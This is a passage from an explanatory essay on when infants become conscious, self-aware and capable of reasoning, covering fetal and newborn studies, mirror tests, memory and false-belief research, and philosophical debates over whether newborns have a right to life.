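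*Magnetoencephalographic signatures of conscious processing before birth* (Moser, Schleger and colleagues, 2021) describes the same test with 56 fetuses. The mothers lay against the sensors while a balloon on the abdomen carried the tones. The team detected brain activity in 43 of the fetuses. Those in weeks 35 to 40 of pregnancy responded to the broken global rule, and those in weeks 25 to 34 did not.

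The study does not show that consciousness begins in week 35. The researchers chose that dividing line to get two groups of similar size, and a direct test found no reliable difference in the effect between the groups. They described the study as exploratory and did not correct for the number of comparisons they made, which raises the chance of a false positive. The mothers could also hear the tones and might have tensed their muscles in response, although the team had asked them to ignore the sounds.

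Frohlich and Bayne report a different objection from the neuroscientist Ghislaine Dehaene-Lambertz. The fetuses responded when the global rule was broken but not when the local one was. They may have heard each group of four tones as a single sound, and the rare group as a different sound. Responding to that difference would require only the kind of change detection that adults manage unconsciously.

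Some scientists doubt that a fetus is ever awake enough to have experiences, because the chemical environment of the womb is sedating. In *What Do Babies Really Know?*, the neuroscientist Koch suggests that a fetus may feel as much as an adult does in deep, dreamless sleep, and that the events of birth, including the first breath, may trigger the first experience. Sal-Sarria and colleagues reply that fetuses have organised cycles of sleep and waking well before birth.

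Ultrasound scans show that between 24 and 36 weeks fetuses become more likely to open their mouths before a hand arrives, as if expecting it. Fetuses also made more expressions resembling crying after their mothers swallowed capsules of kale powder than after carrot powder. Reissland (2026), in *Can We Talk About Fetal Consciousness?*, regards such behaviour as showing elements of consciousness, but accepts that it is very hard to tell an intentional movement from a reflex. Fetuses might also anticipate a touch without feeling it, just as adults adjust their balance before a movement without noticing.

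### Brain networks at birth

A set of brain regions called the default mode network becomes more active when an adult's mind wanders, while the dorsal attention network becomes more active when she attends to something around her. In a conscious adult, activity in one network tends to fall as activity in the other rises. Anaesthesia and severe brain damage disturb this alternation, and it returns as patients recover.

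Hu, Cusack and Naci (2022), in *Typical and disrupted brain circuitry for conscious awareness*, found both networks in scans of nearly 300 babies born at term and 73 babies born early and scanned at around their due dates. The two networks also alternated, though more weakly than in adults, and were less well organised. Earlier studies had given mixed results. One in 2007 failed to detect the default mode network in infants, another in 2009 found a "primitive and incomplete" version at two weeks, and a third in 2011 found that the main networks in infants were largely confined to areas for sensation and movement.

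Hu and colleagues conclude that newborns have key features of the brain infrastructure that gives rise to conscious awareness. This removes one reason to think newborns cannot be conscious, which is that their brains lack the necessary long-distance connections. It is weaker evidence that they are conscious, because the default mode network sometimes stays connected in unconscious people, and people can be conscious without it being active. Adults use this network when they reflect on themselves, but finding it in a newborn does not mean that she does so too.

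### Many uncertain signs together

Bayne, Frohlich and colleagues accept that no single marker can establish when consciousness begins. They propose collecting many markers from different kinds of experiment and checking whether they appear at about the same age. If several do, the best explanation may be that consciousness has emerged by then. Doctors reason similarly when they diagnose an illness from a group of symptoms, each of which could have another cause. The method also does not require choosing a theory of consciousness first.

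Frohlich and Bayne's 2024 paper adds a rule for weighing the markers. The presence of a marker should be weighed by its specificity, meaning how rarely it occurs without consciousness. The absence of a marker should be weighed by its sensitivity, meaning how rarely a conscious being lacks it. For example, someone who describes their experiences is almost certainly conscious, but plenty of conscious beings cannot speak, so the girl's silence is no evidence that she feels nothing.

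Besides brain networks and the local-global response, their cluster includes certain kinds of attention. By four months, for instance, babies can learn to resist glancing at a flash because something more attractive is about to appear elsewhere. The cluster also includes the McGurk effect, in which someone who hears "ba" while watching lips form "ga" perceives "da". Adults do not experience it if they are not conscious of the lips. Babies show the effect consistently from five months.

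Frohlich and Bayne conclude that consciousness is likely present by five months, if not earlier, and find it plausible that newborns have at least brief periods of it. Frohlich had earlier made a bolder claim about the 2023 review in *New research sheds fresh light on the mystery of infant consciousness*, citing evidence that some form of experience is present by birth and perhaps in late pregnancy. The brain evidence suggests that consciousness begins around birth, but the behavioural markers in the cluster appear only months later.

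Taylor and Bremner (2024), in *Cluster Kinds and the Developmental Origins of Consciousness*, like the method but object that other markers suggest consciousness begins late. Babies usually begin to point at things around their first birthday, for example, and deliberate control over their actions develops gradually over the same period. Someone who built a cluster from abilities like these could conclude that consciousness begins at about age one.

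The rule about sensitivity partly answers this. A baby who does not point may lack the muscle control, or may not yet understand that other people can follow her finger. Adults who cannot move their arms do not point either, and they are fully conscious. A baby's failure to point is therefore poor evidence that she is not conscious, and any early markers she shows can still count as evidence that she is.

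But the reply works only if the early markers are specific to consciousness in babies, and researchers have shown this kind of specificity only in adults, if at all. Frohlich and Bayne acknowledge that they still need a way to decide how much weight to give each marker. The markers may also form two clusters, one around birth and another around the first birthday. Taylor and Bremner are optimistic that the method can handle such conflicts. The early cluster may mark the start of feeling and perceiving, and the later one the start of more deliberate and reflective thought.

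### What researchers believe

Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers (2026), in *A survey of views about infant consciousness*, asked people at two academic conferences in 2025, one on infant consciousness in New York and the other on consciousness in general in Crete. Of the 247 who replied, 75 per cent thought that newborns are typically conscious, 9 per cent thought they are not, and 16 per cent took no side. They also said when they thought consciousness and self-consciousness first develop:

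| Stage | Consciousness | Self-consciousness |
|---|---|---|
| Before 24 weeks of pregnancy | 13% | 4% |
| From about 24 weeks until birth | 44% | 6% |
| At birth | 10% | 2% |
| In the first six months | 13% | 22% |
| After about six months | 6% | 49% |
| Agnostic or other | 14% | 15% |

So the late-onset view of consciousness had few supporters, though reviews often present it as one end of an evenly spread debate. It had fewer than the view that consciousness begins before 24 weeks, which *Consciousness in the cradle* did not include among its candidate answers. Neuroscientists were less likely than philosophers to think that newborns are conscious (66 per cent against 83 per cent), but the difference could be due to chance.

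The survey measures opinion, and only among people who chose to answer. About a fifth of those registered for the conferences responded, and most respondents were Western academics. Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers say that future surveys should include more people from other parts of the world and more clinicians, who see newborns every day. They defined consciousness for their respondents but not "self-consciousness", which people may have taken to mean anything from a sense of one's own body to thinking about one's own life.

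Only 75 per cent said that newborns are conscious, yet 87 per cent ticked a box saying that newborns have sensory experiences. Perhaps some who doubted that newborns are conscious were describing what their experiences would be like if they were. The respondents also attributed consciousness fairly readily, since 21 per cent thought that at least some plants have it.

### Acting without an answer

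Doctors and parents have to decide how to treat babies before researchers agree on when consciousness begins. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that once the evidence shows a realistic possibility that a being can feel, it is irresponsible to ignore that possibility, and we should take precautions in proportion to the risk. Scientists can say how strong the evidence is, but deciding which precautions are proportionate involves values, so Birch wants ordinary citizens to help decide.

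In the 1980s, some doctors withheld anaesthesia from babies because nobody had shown that babies feel pain. Birch's approach reverses that burden of proof. The case for precaution is easy to make for a newborn at term, since most of the theories allow that she is conscious, the markers also suggest it, and soothing her takes little effort. It is harder to make for less mature babies, because the evidence is thinner and the drugs carry more risk. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites Birch, among others, for the possibility of consciousness before 24 weeks, based on activity in the midbrain. If that possibility is realistic, surgeons who operate on a fetus in the womb have a reason to consider pain relief even before 24 weeks, but they would have to weigh it against the risks to the pregnant woman and the fetus.

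Such precaution aims to prevent suffering. It gives the nurse a reason to comfort the girl during the heel prick, and a farmer a reason to use a local anaesthetic before removing a calf's horns. Few people conclude that the calf has as strong a right to life as an adult human, so anyone who thinks the girl does needs a further reason.

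## When does a child become aware of itself and able to reason?

Nearly half of the researchers in the 2026 survey thought self-consciousness begins after the first six months, but self-awareness and reasoning each take several forms, which appear years apart.

Southgate (2026), in *How does the developing mind construct a self?*, distinguishes two kinds of self-awareness. A baby can use information about her own body from her skin, muscles and eyes to guide her movements without thinking about herself. A child with a concept of self can think about herself, such as when she hides behind a curtain and wonders whether her feet are showing. Southgate thinks newborns probably lack this concept.

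### A newborn's sense of her own body

When something brushes a newborn's cheek, she often turns towards it with her mouth open, ready to suck. Doctors call this rooting. If she roots less when her own hand brushes her cheek than when something else does, her brain must be treating the two touches differently.

Rochat and Hespos (1997), in *Differential Rooting Response by Neonates*, watched five newborns and eleven four-week-olds. They compared how the babies responded when their own hand happened to touch their cheek and when an experimenter's finger touched it. The newborns rooted more at the experimenter's finger, while the four-week-olds rooted more at their own hands. Rochat and Hespos take both results as evidence that from birth babies can tell their own touch from someone else's, and they relate the reversal to what babies learn and want to do in their first weeks.

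Five newborns is a very small sample, and a difference in either direction would have supported the claim. The finding is still plausible, because the two touches give a baby different information. When she touches her own cheek, she feels it in her hand as well as her cheek, and her brain has just sent the command to move. Adults find it hard to tickle themselves for a similar reason, and this doesn't require them to think about themselves.

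Another experiment tested whether newborns notice when a touch they see matches a touch they feel. *Body Perception in Newborns* (Filippetti, Johnson and colleagues, 2013) studied 40 babies between 12 and 103 hours old. Each baby watched a screen that showed a five-month-old's face being stroked on the cheek with a paintbrush. An experimenter stroked the baby's own cheek, either at the same moment or five seconds out of step.

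The half of the babies who saw the face the right way up looked at it for about 55 seconds when the strokes matched in time and 39 seconds when they did not. When the researchers included the periods they had discarded for inattention, the gap shrank from 15 seconds to 8 but was still unlikely to be due to chance. The other babies saw the same face upside down, and the timing made no reliable difference to how long they looked.

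Filippetti and colleagues argue that the babies noticed the match only when the face was relevant to their own bodies. In a related effect, adults who feel a brush stroking their face in time with one they see stroking a stranger's face begin to see the stranger's face as a little more like their own. But the researchers do not know whether the newborns took the face to be theirs. Newborns respond differently to upright and upside-down faces in general, so the babies may simply have followed the brush better on an upright one.

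### The mirror test

To find out when a child has a concept of herself, psychologists most often use a mirror. Beulah Amsterdam published the test in 1972, and Michael Lewis and Jeanne Brooks-Gunn made it famous later that decade. It usually goes like this:

1. The child spends some time in front of a mirror, so that the researchers can see how she normally behaves there.
2. The researchers cover the mirror and secretly put a spot of colour on her nose.
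3. They uncover the mirror and watch whether she touches her own nose.
4. In some versions, a researcher then points to the reflection and asks who it is.

Researchers mark the child secretly because one who felt the paint might reach for it without recognising herself. LibreTexts' *Development of Sense of Self* describes Lewis and Brooks-Gunn's version, in which mothers pretended to wipe something off their children's faces and left a spot of rouge. The children were between 9 and 24 months old, and most came to recognise themselves between 15 and 24 months. According to Southgate, roughly half of children in Western countries pass by 18 months and almost all by 24 months. Younger children often treat the reflection as a playmate or touch the spot in the mirror instead of the one on their face, the psychologist Norbert Zmyj told Scientific American.

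Researchers score the test differently, so pass rates from different studies are only roughly comparable. In *The self-reference memory bias is preceded by an other-reference bias in infancy*, a child passed only by touching her face on or near the mark. In *Emerging Self-Representation Presents a Challenge When Perspectives Conflict*, a child who left the mark alone could also pass by using her own name or a word such as "me".

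Children who pass the mirror test also differ from others of their age in ways that have little to do with mirrors, which suggests they have learned more than how mirrors work. According to Southgate, they are more likely to use personal pronouns and to show embarrassment and empathy. She and her colleagues also gave 18-month-olds a memory task in which some objects belonged to the child and others to someone else. Children who recognised themselves in a mirror remembered their own objects better, as adults do, while those who did not yet do so remembered the other person's better.

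In another task, what the child could see conflicted with what someone else could see. Only the children who had passed the mirror test seemed to find this difficult, presumably because the others were not keeping their own view in mind. The two groups did equally well on other measures, so the children who passed were not just more advanced in general. These results make it likely that many children begin to think about themselves in the middle of their second year.

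### Children who leave the mark alone

The usual ages for passing the mirror test come from studies in Western countries. Broesch and colleagues (2011) gave the test to children aged 18 months to six years in Kenya and several other countries, and in some of these places almost none touched the mark. Jarrett (2016), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes studies that found children passing later, sometimes by years, in rural India, Cameroon, Fiji and Peru.

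These children probably did have some idea of themselves, since a typical five-year-old in any country can tell you her name and what she did yesterday. She may leave the mark alone because she assumes an adult put it there for a reason, because a spot on her face doesn't bother her, or because she has little experience of mirrors. Broesch and colleagues suggested that the results reflect differences in how much independence communities encourage in children, rather than an inability to recognise oneself.

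Josephine Ross and colleagues (2017) gave toddlers in Scotland, Turkey and Zambia the mirror test and also asked them to hand over a mat they were standing on, which requires a child to realise that her own body is in the way. The Scottish toddlers did best on the mirror test, and the Zambian toddlers did best on the mat test. If the researchers had used only the mirror test, they might have concluded that self-awareness develops later in Zambia.

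More recent work in Vanuatu, an island nation in the Pacific, suggests that some of the other studies stopped at too young an age. Earlier studies in similar communities had reported low pass rates among children of 18 to 24 months. Petrović, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Mirror Self-Recognition in ni-Vanuatu Toddlers*, tested 56 children aged 17 to 36 months in a rural farming community. Only 29 per cent passed, the youngest at 24 months, but most children were passing by the end of their third year. Children who passed were also more likely to look embarrassed or groom themselves in front of the mirror, which suggests that the test was valid there too.

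Passing the test is therefore fairly good evidence that a child can think about herself, but failing it is weak evidence that she cannot. Markers of consciousness in younger babies are likewise stronger evidence when present than when absent.

### What helps a child recognise herself?

Touch seems to help toddlers recognise themselves in a mirror. Lisa Chinn and colleagues put small vibrating discs on the foreheads and cheeks of toddlers aged about 14 months, who reached up to touch them, first without a mirror and then in front of one. A second group had the same sessions with a mirror but no discs. The researchers saw the children every month until each passed the mirror test or reached 21 months. The University of Texas at Austin's *First Recognition of Self in the Mirror Is Spurred by Touch* reports that self-recognition came about two months earlier than usual in the toddlers who touched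 their faces more often.

Self-recognition depends partly on practice, since a game with vibrating discs could help a child pass the mirror test two months sooner. If passing the test made a child a person, the age at which she became one would also depend partly on practice.

Southgate proposes that other people's attention starts the process much earlier. When a parent looks into a baby's eyes, the baby's heart rate changes. An unexpected change in heartbeat is more likely to reach awareness than a steady rhythm, so the baby may begin to notice a feeling in her own body. The baby also expects that people who look and speak in this way are referring to something. On Southgate's account, these expectations eventually lead her to form an idea of what they are referring to, which is herself. Some evidence supports the early steps. Six-month-olds who had shared more eye contact with a caregiver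 were better at detecting when a moving shape kept time with their own heartbeat. But that is a correlation, and nobody has yet shown that eye contact produces a concept of self.

### Being the same person tomorrow

A child who recognises her reflection knows something about herself in the present. She may not yet think of herself as someone who existed last week and will exist next year, which Locke's definition of a person requires.

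Rochat (2003), in *Five levels of self-awareness as they unfold early in life*, describes a sequence from birth to the age of four or five. At the first level, a baby distinguishes her own body from everything else. At the second, from about two months, she explores how her movements affect her surroundings. At the third, she recognises herself in the mirror. At the fourth, she understands that she remains the same person when her appearance changes, so she can identify herself in an old photograph. At the fifth, she is aware of how she appears to other people and may care a lot about it.

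Daniel Povinelli and colleagues (1996) tested the step from the third level to the fourth. They filmed children playing a game while an experimenter secretly put a large sticker in each child's hair, then played the film back a few minutes later. Few three-year-olds reached up for the sticker, but most four-year-olds did. Three-year-olds could often say that they were the child on the screen, but they did not seem to grasp that what had happened to that child affected them now. The test may underestimate three-year-olds, since reasoning about a film is less familiar to them than reasoning about a mirror. Even so, children pass the film test two years or more after the mirror test, which suggests that a lasting sense of self develops well after they can recognise their own faces.

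### Why nobody remembers being a baby

Most adults' earliest memories date from when they were three or four. Freud called the lack of earlier memories infantile amnesia. Babies may never form memories of particular events, or they may form them and later lose access to them.

Babies remember some things. *The ubiquity of episodic-like memory during infancy* (Behm, Turk-Browne and Kibbe, 2025) reviews experiments in which babies as young as three days recognised a picture they had been shown for a long time, and others in which the memory lasted two weeks. In another kind of experiment, researchers hang a mobile over a baby's cot and tie it to her ankle with a ribbon, so that kicking makes it move. Up to three days later, three-month-olds still kick harder for that mobile than for a new one. If the researchers change the surroundings, the extra kicking disappears.

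Behm and colleagues suggest that the baby's memory is tied to a particular place, as memories of events are, but it might also be a learned habit that needs the right trigger. Babies become able to learn from a brief look at a picture sometime between six and nine months, later than they can learn from long exposure.

Yates and colleagues (2025), in *Hippocampal encoding of memories in human infants*, looked for memory formation in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that adults need to remember events. They scanned 26 awake infants aged four months to two years. Each infant saw unfamiliar pictures of faces, objects and scenes. About a minute after each picture, she saw it again next to a new one of the same kind. The researchers treated a longer look at the old picture as a sign that she remembered it, then checked how active her hippocampus had been when she first saw it.

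The infants' hippocampus had been more active when they first saw the pictures they later looked at longer. The link was reliable only in infants older than one year, who made up half the group. Younger infants' visual areas responded just as strongly, so a weak scanner signal does not fully explain the difference. Columbia University's *Why Don't We Remember Being a Baby?* (2025) adds that the same researchers had earlier found that the hippocampus helps infants as young as three months learn patterns that repeat across events. Babies may therefore learn what usually happens before they can store memories of single events.

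The experiment tested memory for single pictures over about a minute, which is much simpler than remembering a birthday party. Yates notes in the International Congress of Infant Studies' *Episodic-like memory in infancy* that a preference for the familiar picture may reflect an incomplete memory. Other researchers usually take a longer look at the new picture as the sign of remembering, so the measure is open to dispute. The link to hippocampal activity makes it more convincing. *Sleep-dependent memory consolidation in infants protects new episodic memories* adds separate evidence, describing a brain response in infants of 14 to 17 months that reflected the particular occasion when they had heard a word.

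If one-year-olds can store such memories, something must later keep adults from recalling them. When researchers used light to reactivate the nerve cells that had stored an early memory in rodents, the adult animals behaved as if they remembered. The memory had survived but could not normally be recalled. The hippocampus also grows many new cells early in life, and these may disrupt older memories. Nobody has shown that the same processes explain why people forget their early memories.

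An adult's lack of memories from her first year therefore does not show that she had no memory then. But an infant may remember a picture without remembering that she was the one who saw it. Southgate also points out that some adults who have lost their memory for events can still describe their own preferences and feelings. A mature sense of self may not depend on recalling particular events, though a child may need such memories to build one.

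### What babies expect of objects and people

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought babies do not understand that hidden things still exist until about eight months, when they begin to search for them. The University of Nottingham's *The beginnings of self-awareness* gives Renée Baillargeon's later estimate as five months. Instead of relying on babies to search, she measured how long they looked at events that should be impossible, a method called violation of expectation. In her best-known experiment, a box stood behind a screen that swung up and backwards like a drawbridge. Babies looked longer when the screen appeared to swing through the place where the box was than when it made the same movement with the box out of the way.

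These babies expected the hidden box to stop the screen, but expecting something is not the same as reasoning about it. An adult who ducks a ball flying towards her has expectations about its path but usually no time to reason about it.

Keeping track of which thing is which comes later. Xu and Carey (1996) showed babies a toy duck coming out from behind a screen and going back, and then a ball doing the same. When the screen was lifted, 12-month-olds looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two, as if one was missing. Ten-month-olds did not, and may not have realised that there were two. In a later study, nine-month-olds succeeded when an experimenter called the toys by different names.

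Babies may manage this earlier with people. *Social Engagement Leads Infants to Represent People as Individuals* (Woo, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 86 infants aged seven to ten months, who watched videos at home. Two adults took turns appearing from behind a screen, which then lifted to show one or both. The infants looked longer than expected when one adult had vanished, whether or not either was the infant's own caregiver. But they did so only when the adults smiled, looked at the camera and spoke warmly. When the adults looked away and spoke in a neutral tone, the infants did not seem to keep track of them as two people.

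### Do toddlers know that other people can be wrong?

To understand minds, a child has to realise that someone can believe something false. In the classic test (Wimmer and Perner, 1983), a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it to another cupboard. The researcher asks the child being tested where Maxi will look for it. Most three-year-olds point to where the chocolate really is, but most children answer correctly by the age of four or five. Wellman and colleagues (2001) found this shift in a combined analysis of 178 studies.

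Three-year-olds might understand more than they can express. To pass the false-belief test, a child has to follow a story and a question, and also resist pointing to where the chocolate really is. Onishi and Baillargeon (2005) therefore removed the question. They showed 15-month-olds a woman who hid a toy in one of two boxes and did not see it move to the other. The infants looked longer when she reached into the box where the toy really was, as if they had expected her to make a mistake. Southgate and two colleagues (2007) reported that two-year-olds looked in advance towards where a mistaken person would reach.

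These findings persuaded many psychologists that children understand false beliefs years before they can pass the spoken test. Then several laboratories failed to replicate the results. In the clearest case, Kampis and colleagues (2021), including Southgate and another of the original researchers, showed the original videos to 160 two-year-olds in two laboratories. Only about half of the children looked towards the correct place, even when the person on the screen was not mistaken about anything.

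The last detail means that the method failed even without false beliefs. If children do not predict what a well-informed person will do, the test cannot show whether they understand what a mistaken person will do. Kampis and colleagues therefore drew no conclusion about what toddlers understand. The case for an early understanding of false beliefs has lost one of its main pieces of evidence, but the question is still open. The evidence that four-year-olds understand false beliefs is much stronger.

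### Abilities that arrive years apart

Planning also develops gradually. McCarty and colleagues (1999) offered babies a loaded spoon with its handle pointing left or right. Nine-month-olds often grabbed it with their preferred hand and put the wrong end in their mouths. Fourteen-month-olds tended to notice the problem before the spoon reached their mouths, and 19-month-olds usually chose the appropriate hand before picking it up. Planning a day ahead, as the toddler does when he wants to please his mother that evening, requires much more foresight.

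Sapience therefore has no single starting date, because the abilities that make it up appear at different ages. Infants have a few expectations about objects and people before their first birthday, but the other abilities appear after it, some of them several years later.

| Capacity | Usual age | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Telling one's own touch from another person's | From birth | Suggestive, from very small samples |
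| Expecting hidden objects to go on existing | About 5 to 8 months | Good, though it may not involve reasoning |
| Storing a memory of a single picture in the hippocampus | About 1 year | Moderate, from one study of 26 infants |
| Planning a simple action before starting it | About 19 months | Moderate |
| Recognising oneself in a mirror | 18 to 24 months in Western countries, often later elsewhere | Good for children who pass, weak for those who fail |
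| Understanding that someone else is mistaken | About 4 years | Strong at 4, disputed before |
| Seeing oneself as lasting through time | About 4 years | Moderate |

These ages are averages, and healthy children differ by many months. At 18 months, about half of Western children recognise themselves in a mirror, so a rule based on the average age would misclassify many of them.

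## Does a right to life depend on what a baby can do now?

Children usually begin to see themselves as lasting through time at about age four. This matters morally on the capacity view, which holds that a being has a right to life only if it already has certain mental capacities. Defenders of the view disagree about which capacities are required but agree that newborns lack them.

### Tooley's argument from desire

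Tooley gave the most explicit argument for the view in 1972. He used "person" to mean a being with a serious right to life, and asked what a being must be like to have that right. His argument has five steps:

1. To say that someone has a right to a thing is to say, roughly, that she is able to want it and that, if she does want it, other people have a duty not to deprive her of it.
2. The right to life is the right of a subject of experiences to go on existing.
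3. So a being has a right to life only if it is able to want to go on existing as a subject of experiences.
4. Nobody can want something without having the concepts needed to understand it.
5. So a being has a right to life only if it has the concept of a self that continues through time, and believes that it is such a self.

Tooley bases the first step on ordinary cases. If a man asks his neighbour to burn down his old shed, the neighbour does not violate the man's rights by burning it, which suggests that the neighbour's duty depends on what the man wants. For the second step, Tooley imagines a technology that replaces all of an adult's memories, beliefs and personality traits with different ones. Her body goes on living, but he thinks we would say the procedure had destroyed her and violated her right to life. For the fourth step, he assumes that every desire is a desire for something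 to be true. Someone who wants an apple wants it to be true that she will soon be eating one, and she can't want that without understanding it.

Tooley thought it obvious that a newborn has no more concept of a continuing self than a newborn kitten. He suggested allowing infanticide for a short period, such as a week after birth, until psychologists could establish when the concept appears. He chose a week for practical reasons, since parents with grounds for wanting a baby's death would usually know them by then. If the concept appears only at about four, his argument would permit killing children much older than he proposed. He could reply that a two-year-old who looks forward to her mother's return already has enough of the concept, but he did not specify how much is enough.

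The first step is open to challenge. A baby cannot want a vaccine, because she has no idea what one is, yet she seems to have a claim to it. Tooley considers a young child who inherits an estate before she is able to want one. He is inclined to say that she has no right to it yet but will acquire one when she matures. In law, however, she already has rights in the property, and trustees look after it for her.

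Another possible analysis of rights is that other people must not take something from you unless you have made it clear that you don't want it. This explains the case of the shed equally well, and it would give the two-day-old girl a right to life, since she has never asked to die. But it would give a mouse a right to life for the same reason. Anyone who prefers this analysis must therefore add a condition about which beings can have rights, which is what the argument was about.

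Tooley later changed the first step of his argument. Rodger, Blackshaw and Miller (2018) report in *Beyond Infanticide* that by 1988 he based rights on interests, which depend on a being's future desires as well as its present ones. He argued that this does not protect newborns, because no single person persists from infancy to adulthood, so the adult's desires are not the newborn's own future desires. A difficulty with this argument is that it implies none of us was ever a newborn.

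### Warren's five traits

Warren reached a similar conclusion while defending abortion. Warren (1973), in *On the Moral and Legal Status of Abortion*, asks how a space traveller who met unfamiliar beings on another planet could tell whether they were people, with full moral rights, or something he could treat as food. She suggests that he look for five traits:

- consciousness, and in particular the capacity to feel pain
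- reasoning, meaning a developed ability to solve new and fairly complex problems
- activity that the being itself initiates
- the ability to communicate about indefinitely many topics
- a concept of oneself, and self-awareness

Warren thinks a being need not have all five traits to be a person, and the first two may be enough. But she thinks it obvious that a being with none of them is not a person, and that only people have full moral rights.

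This test does not settle whether late fetuses and newborns are persons. Warren allows that a fetus late in pregnancy can apparently feel pain, and a newborn at term very likely can. If so, both have at least one of the traits. To exclude them, she must hold that consciousness without reasoning is not enough for personhood. That may be true, but it is not obvious, and she offers little argument for it beyond appealing to the meaning of "person".

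Many readers objected that her reasoning would permit infanticide. In a 1982 postscript, Warren accepted that killing a newborn is not murder but argued that it is almost always wrong in a society like the United States. Newborns are so close to being persons that killing one needs a very strong justification, as does killing a dolphin or a chimpanzee. Other people are eager to adopt babies, and most taxpayers would rather support unwanted infants than allow anyone to kill them. After birth, keeping the baby alive also no longer threatens the mother's health.

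Most of these reasons depend on circumstances. Warren concluded that killing a baby is not necessarily wrong in a society so poor that caring for the baby would endanger other people's survival, if no other society can help. She also thought it right to withhold treatment from a baby whose life would be short or miserable, if the parents chose not to prolong that life.

The postscript fits badly with the original article. In 1973 Warren wrote that a fully developed fetus's resemblance to a person gave it no more right to life than a newborn guppy. In 1982 she wrote that newborns were not much more like persons than nine-month fetuses, but she compared newborns with dolphins. If the later comparison is right, a late fetus has a much stronger claim to life than she had allowed. In *Infanticide and the Liberal View on Abortion* (2000), Robert Card argues that the reasoning in the postscript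 undermines her main argument. Furlan describes how Warren later included infants in the moral community, in a 1997 book, partly because they are sentient and other people care about them. He objects that many fetuses would qualify on the same grounds.

### Singer, Kuhse and the first month

Peter Singer is a utilitarian, so he considers the consequences of a death and not only whose rights it violates. On Pauer Studer's reading in *Peter Singer on Euthanasia*, he holds that killing can be wrong because it goes against a being's desire to live or because it destroys the pleasure it would have had. A newborn has no desire to go on living. Killing her is therefore directly wrong only if her life would have contained more pleasure than pain, though the effects on her parents and others also count.

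Singer drew practical conclusions in *Practical Ethics* (1979) and, with the philosopher Helga Kuhse, in *Should the Baby Live?* (1985). The later book opens with the claim that "some infants with severe disabilities should be killed", as the Institute for Social Ecology, a hostile critic, points out. Kuhse and Singer had in mind cases where the parents and doctors agree that a baby's prospects are very poor. A reply to them, *Against Infanticide*, accepts that a severely ill newborn may sometimes be better off dead and that doctors may then stop treatment, but still opposes killing her.

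In a passage from *Practical Ethics* quoted in Skeptic Ink's *Freethought #Fridayreads* (2014), Singer says that in everyday life we should act as if infants have a right to life from birth. But he suggests that, at least in some circumstances, the full legal right might begin a little later, perhaps after a month. He adds that the absolute protection of infants is a distinctively Christian attitude, and that many other societies have practised infanticide.

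Singer later came to doubt the one-month waiting period. It is an awkward compromise on his theory because, in any way that matters to the argument, a one-month-old is no closer than a one-day-old to seeing herself as lasting through time. A cutoff at one month leaves a wide safety margin before self-awareness appears, but a cutoff at birth leaves a slightly wider one and is much easier for doctors and courts to identify.

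### "After-birth abortion"

The argument reached a far larger audience in 2012, when the Journal of Medical Ethics published "After-birth abortion: why should the baby live?" online. In it, the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Francesca Minerva noted that many people accept abortion for reasons unrelated to the fetus's health, such as when a woman has lost her partner and cannot cope with a child alone. They argued that if those circumstances justify abortion, the same circumstances just after the birth justify killing the newborn.

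In "After-Birth Abortion: Why Should the Baby Live?" (2012), Alberto Giubilini and Francesca Minerva argued that a newborn has the same moral status as a fetus because neither is a person. By "person" they meant someone able to value her own existence, so that losing it is a loss to her. They held that death harms a being with aims if it prevents her from achieving them, but that a newborn has no aims yet. They also denied that a newborn has a claim to become a person just because she could become one. On this view, parents may have a healthy baby killed if raising her would be too great a burden.

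They also had to explain why the parents should not offer the baby for adoption. They answered that adoption might hurt the mother more than the baby's death would, since she may keep hoping that the child will return. This would be a weak reason for killing someone with even a modest interest in living. It works only because they give no weight to a newborn's interest in becoming a person.

Whether newborns have aims depends on what counts as an aim. *The Moral Insignificance of Self‐consciousness* criticises the claim that they have none as unsupported, and as implausible given what newborns can perceive and learn. A hungry baby who turns towards the breast may have a simple aim. If that is enough, newborns qualify as persons, and so do many animals. Requiring a plan for the future would exclude newborns, but it might also exclude some toddlers.

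Other critics attacked the comparison with abortion. Rini (2013), in *Of course the baby should live*, thinks the paper confuses two arguments, only one of which relies on the fetus and the newborn having the same status. Manninen, who supports abortion rights, argues in *Yes, the baby should live* that permitting abortion does not commit anyone to permitting infanticide. Only the pregnant woman can carry a fetus, but anyone can feed a newborn, so a defence of abortion based on a woman's right to control her body gives parents no right to have a baby killed.

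Giubilini and Minerva chose the term "after-birth abortion" over "infanticide" to emphasise that they were comparing newborns with fetuses. O'Callaghan objects in *Are There Failed Persons?* that the term depends on denying that a newborn is a child.

Within days, Julian Savulescu, editor of the Journal of Medical Ethics, used the journal's blog to defend publishing the paper. Savulescu (2013), *Abortion, infanticide and allowing babies to die, 40 years on*, described the reaction as unprecedented for a paper in an academic medical ethics journal. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, reported that the paper was denounced in the US House of Representatives. According to a later BioEdge report, one blogger wrote that there was an ethical imperative to kill the paper's two authors and published their photographs and contact details.

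Giubilini and Minerva (2012), in *An open letter from Giubilini and Minerva*, apologised for the offence and said they had written for other bioethicists. They called the original paper "a pure exercise of logic", starting from Tooley's definition of a person, and denied that they had ever wanted to legalise infanticide. Minerva later described the idea as purely hypothetical, according to *Are some controversial views in bioethics Juvenalian satire without irony?*. Readers had some reason to take it as a real proposal, since the paper had concluded that there were "no reasons for banning after-birth abortions". Savulescu, who also opposed legalisation, devoted a special issue of the journal to the subject in 2013, with 31 other articles.

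If the argument shows only that its conclusion follows from its premises, someone who is certain that killing a healthy newborn is wrong can conclude that one of the premises is false. An article in Public Discourse, an online journal, did this by rejecting the argument's definition of a person.

### People who are asleep or in a coma

A woman in a dreamless sleep is not thinking about her future and may not want anything at that moment. If her right to life depends on her desires, she seems to lose it every night.

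Tooley saw this problem and amended his account. Killing someone also violates her right to life if she would want to live now if she were not temporarily unconscious, emotionally disturbed or conditioned to want the opposite. A depressed man who says he wishes he were dead therefore keeps his right. The sleeping woman keeps hers because she still has the concept of a lasting self, which a newborn does not yet have.

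The critic in Public Discourse gives the example of Linda, who is on life support after an aneurysm and may not regain consciousness for a month, and asks how far from thinking she can be before she stops being a person. Tooley's answer seems adequate here if her brain still holds her memories and plans. If she had arranged to visit her sister in the spring, she would still have everything she needs to want that visit, even though she can't think about it now.

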